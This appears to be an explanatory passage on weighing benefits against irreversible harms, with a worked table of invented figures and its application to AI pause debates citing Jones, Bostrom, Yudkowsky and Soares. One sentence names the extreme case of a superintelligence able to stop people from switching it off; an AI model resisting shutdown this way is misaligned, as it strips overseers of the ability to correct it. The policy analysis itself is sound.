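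Weighing benefits against threats is different when people can't undo a mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology will bring $10 billion of benefits a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it will also do $60 billion of harm a year. People could find out whether it would do that harm by studying it for one year.

| Choice | If people can stop it after a year | If nobody can stop it |
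|---|---|---|
| Launch now | $85 billion expected gain | $40 billion expected gain |
| Study it for a year first | $81 billion expected gain | $81 billion expected gain |

People should launch the technology immediately if they can stop it later, since a bad first year does less harm on average than a year's delay. If they can't stop it, they should wait, even though the technology and the odds are the same. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that reaches a similar conclusion about transformative technologies whose harms are partly irreversible.

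Several steps in AI could be of this kind, such as publishing a dangerous open-weight model or letting AI replace a country's officials and soldiers. A superintelligence that could stop people from switching it off would be the extreme case.

Delaying advanced AI is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Bostrom expects them to learn the most once they have a finished system to study, so he wants the pause to come late. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could be too late to stop the system by then.
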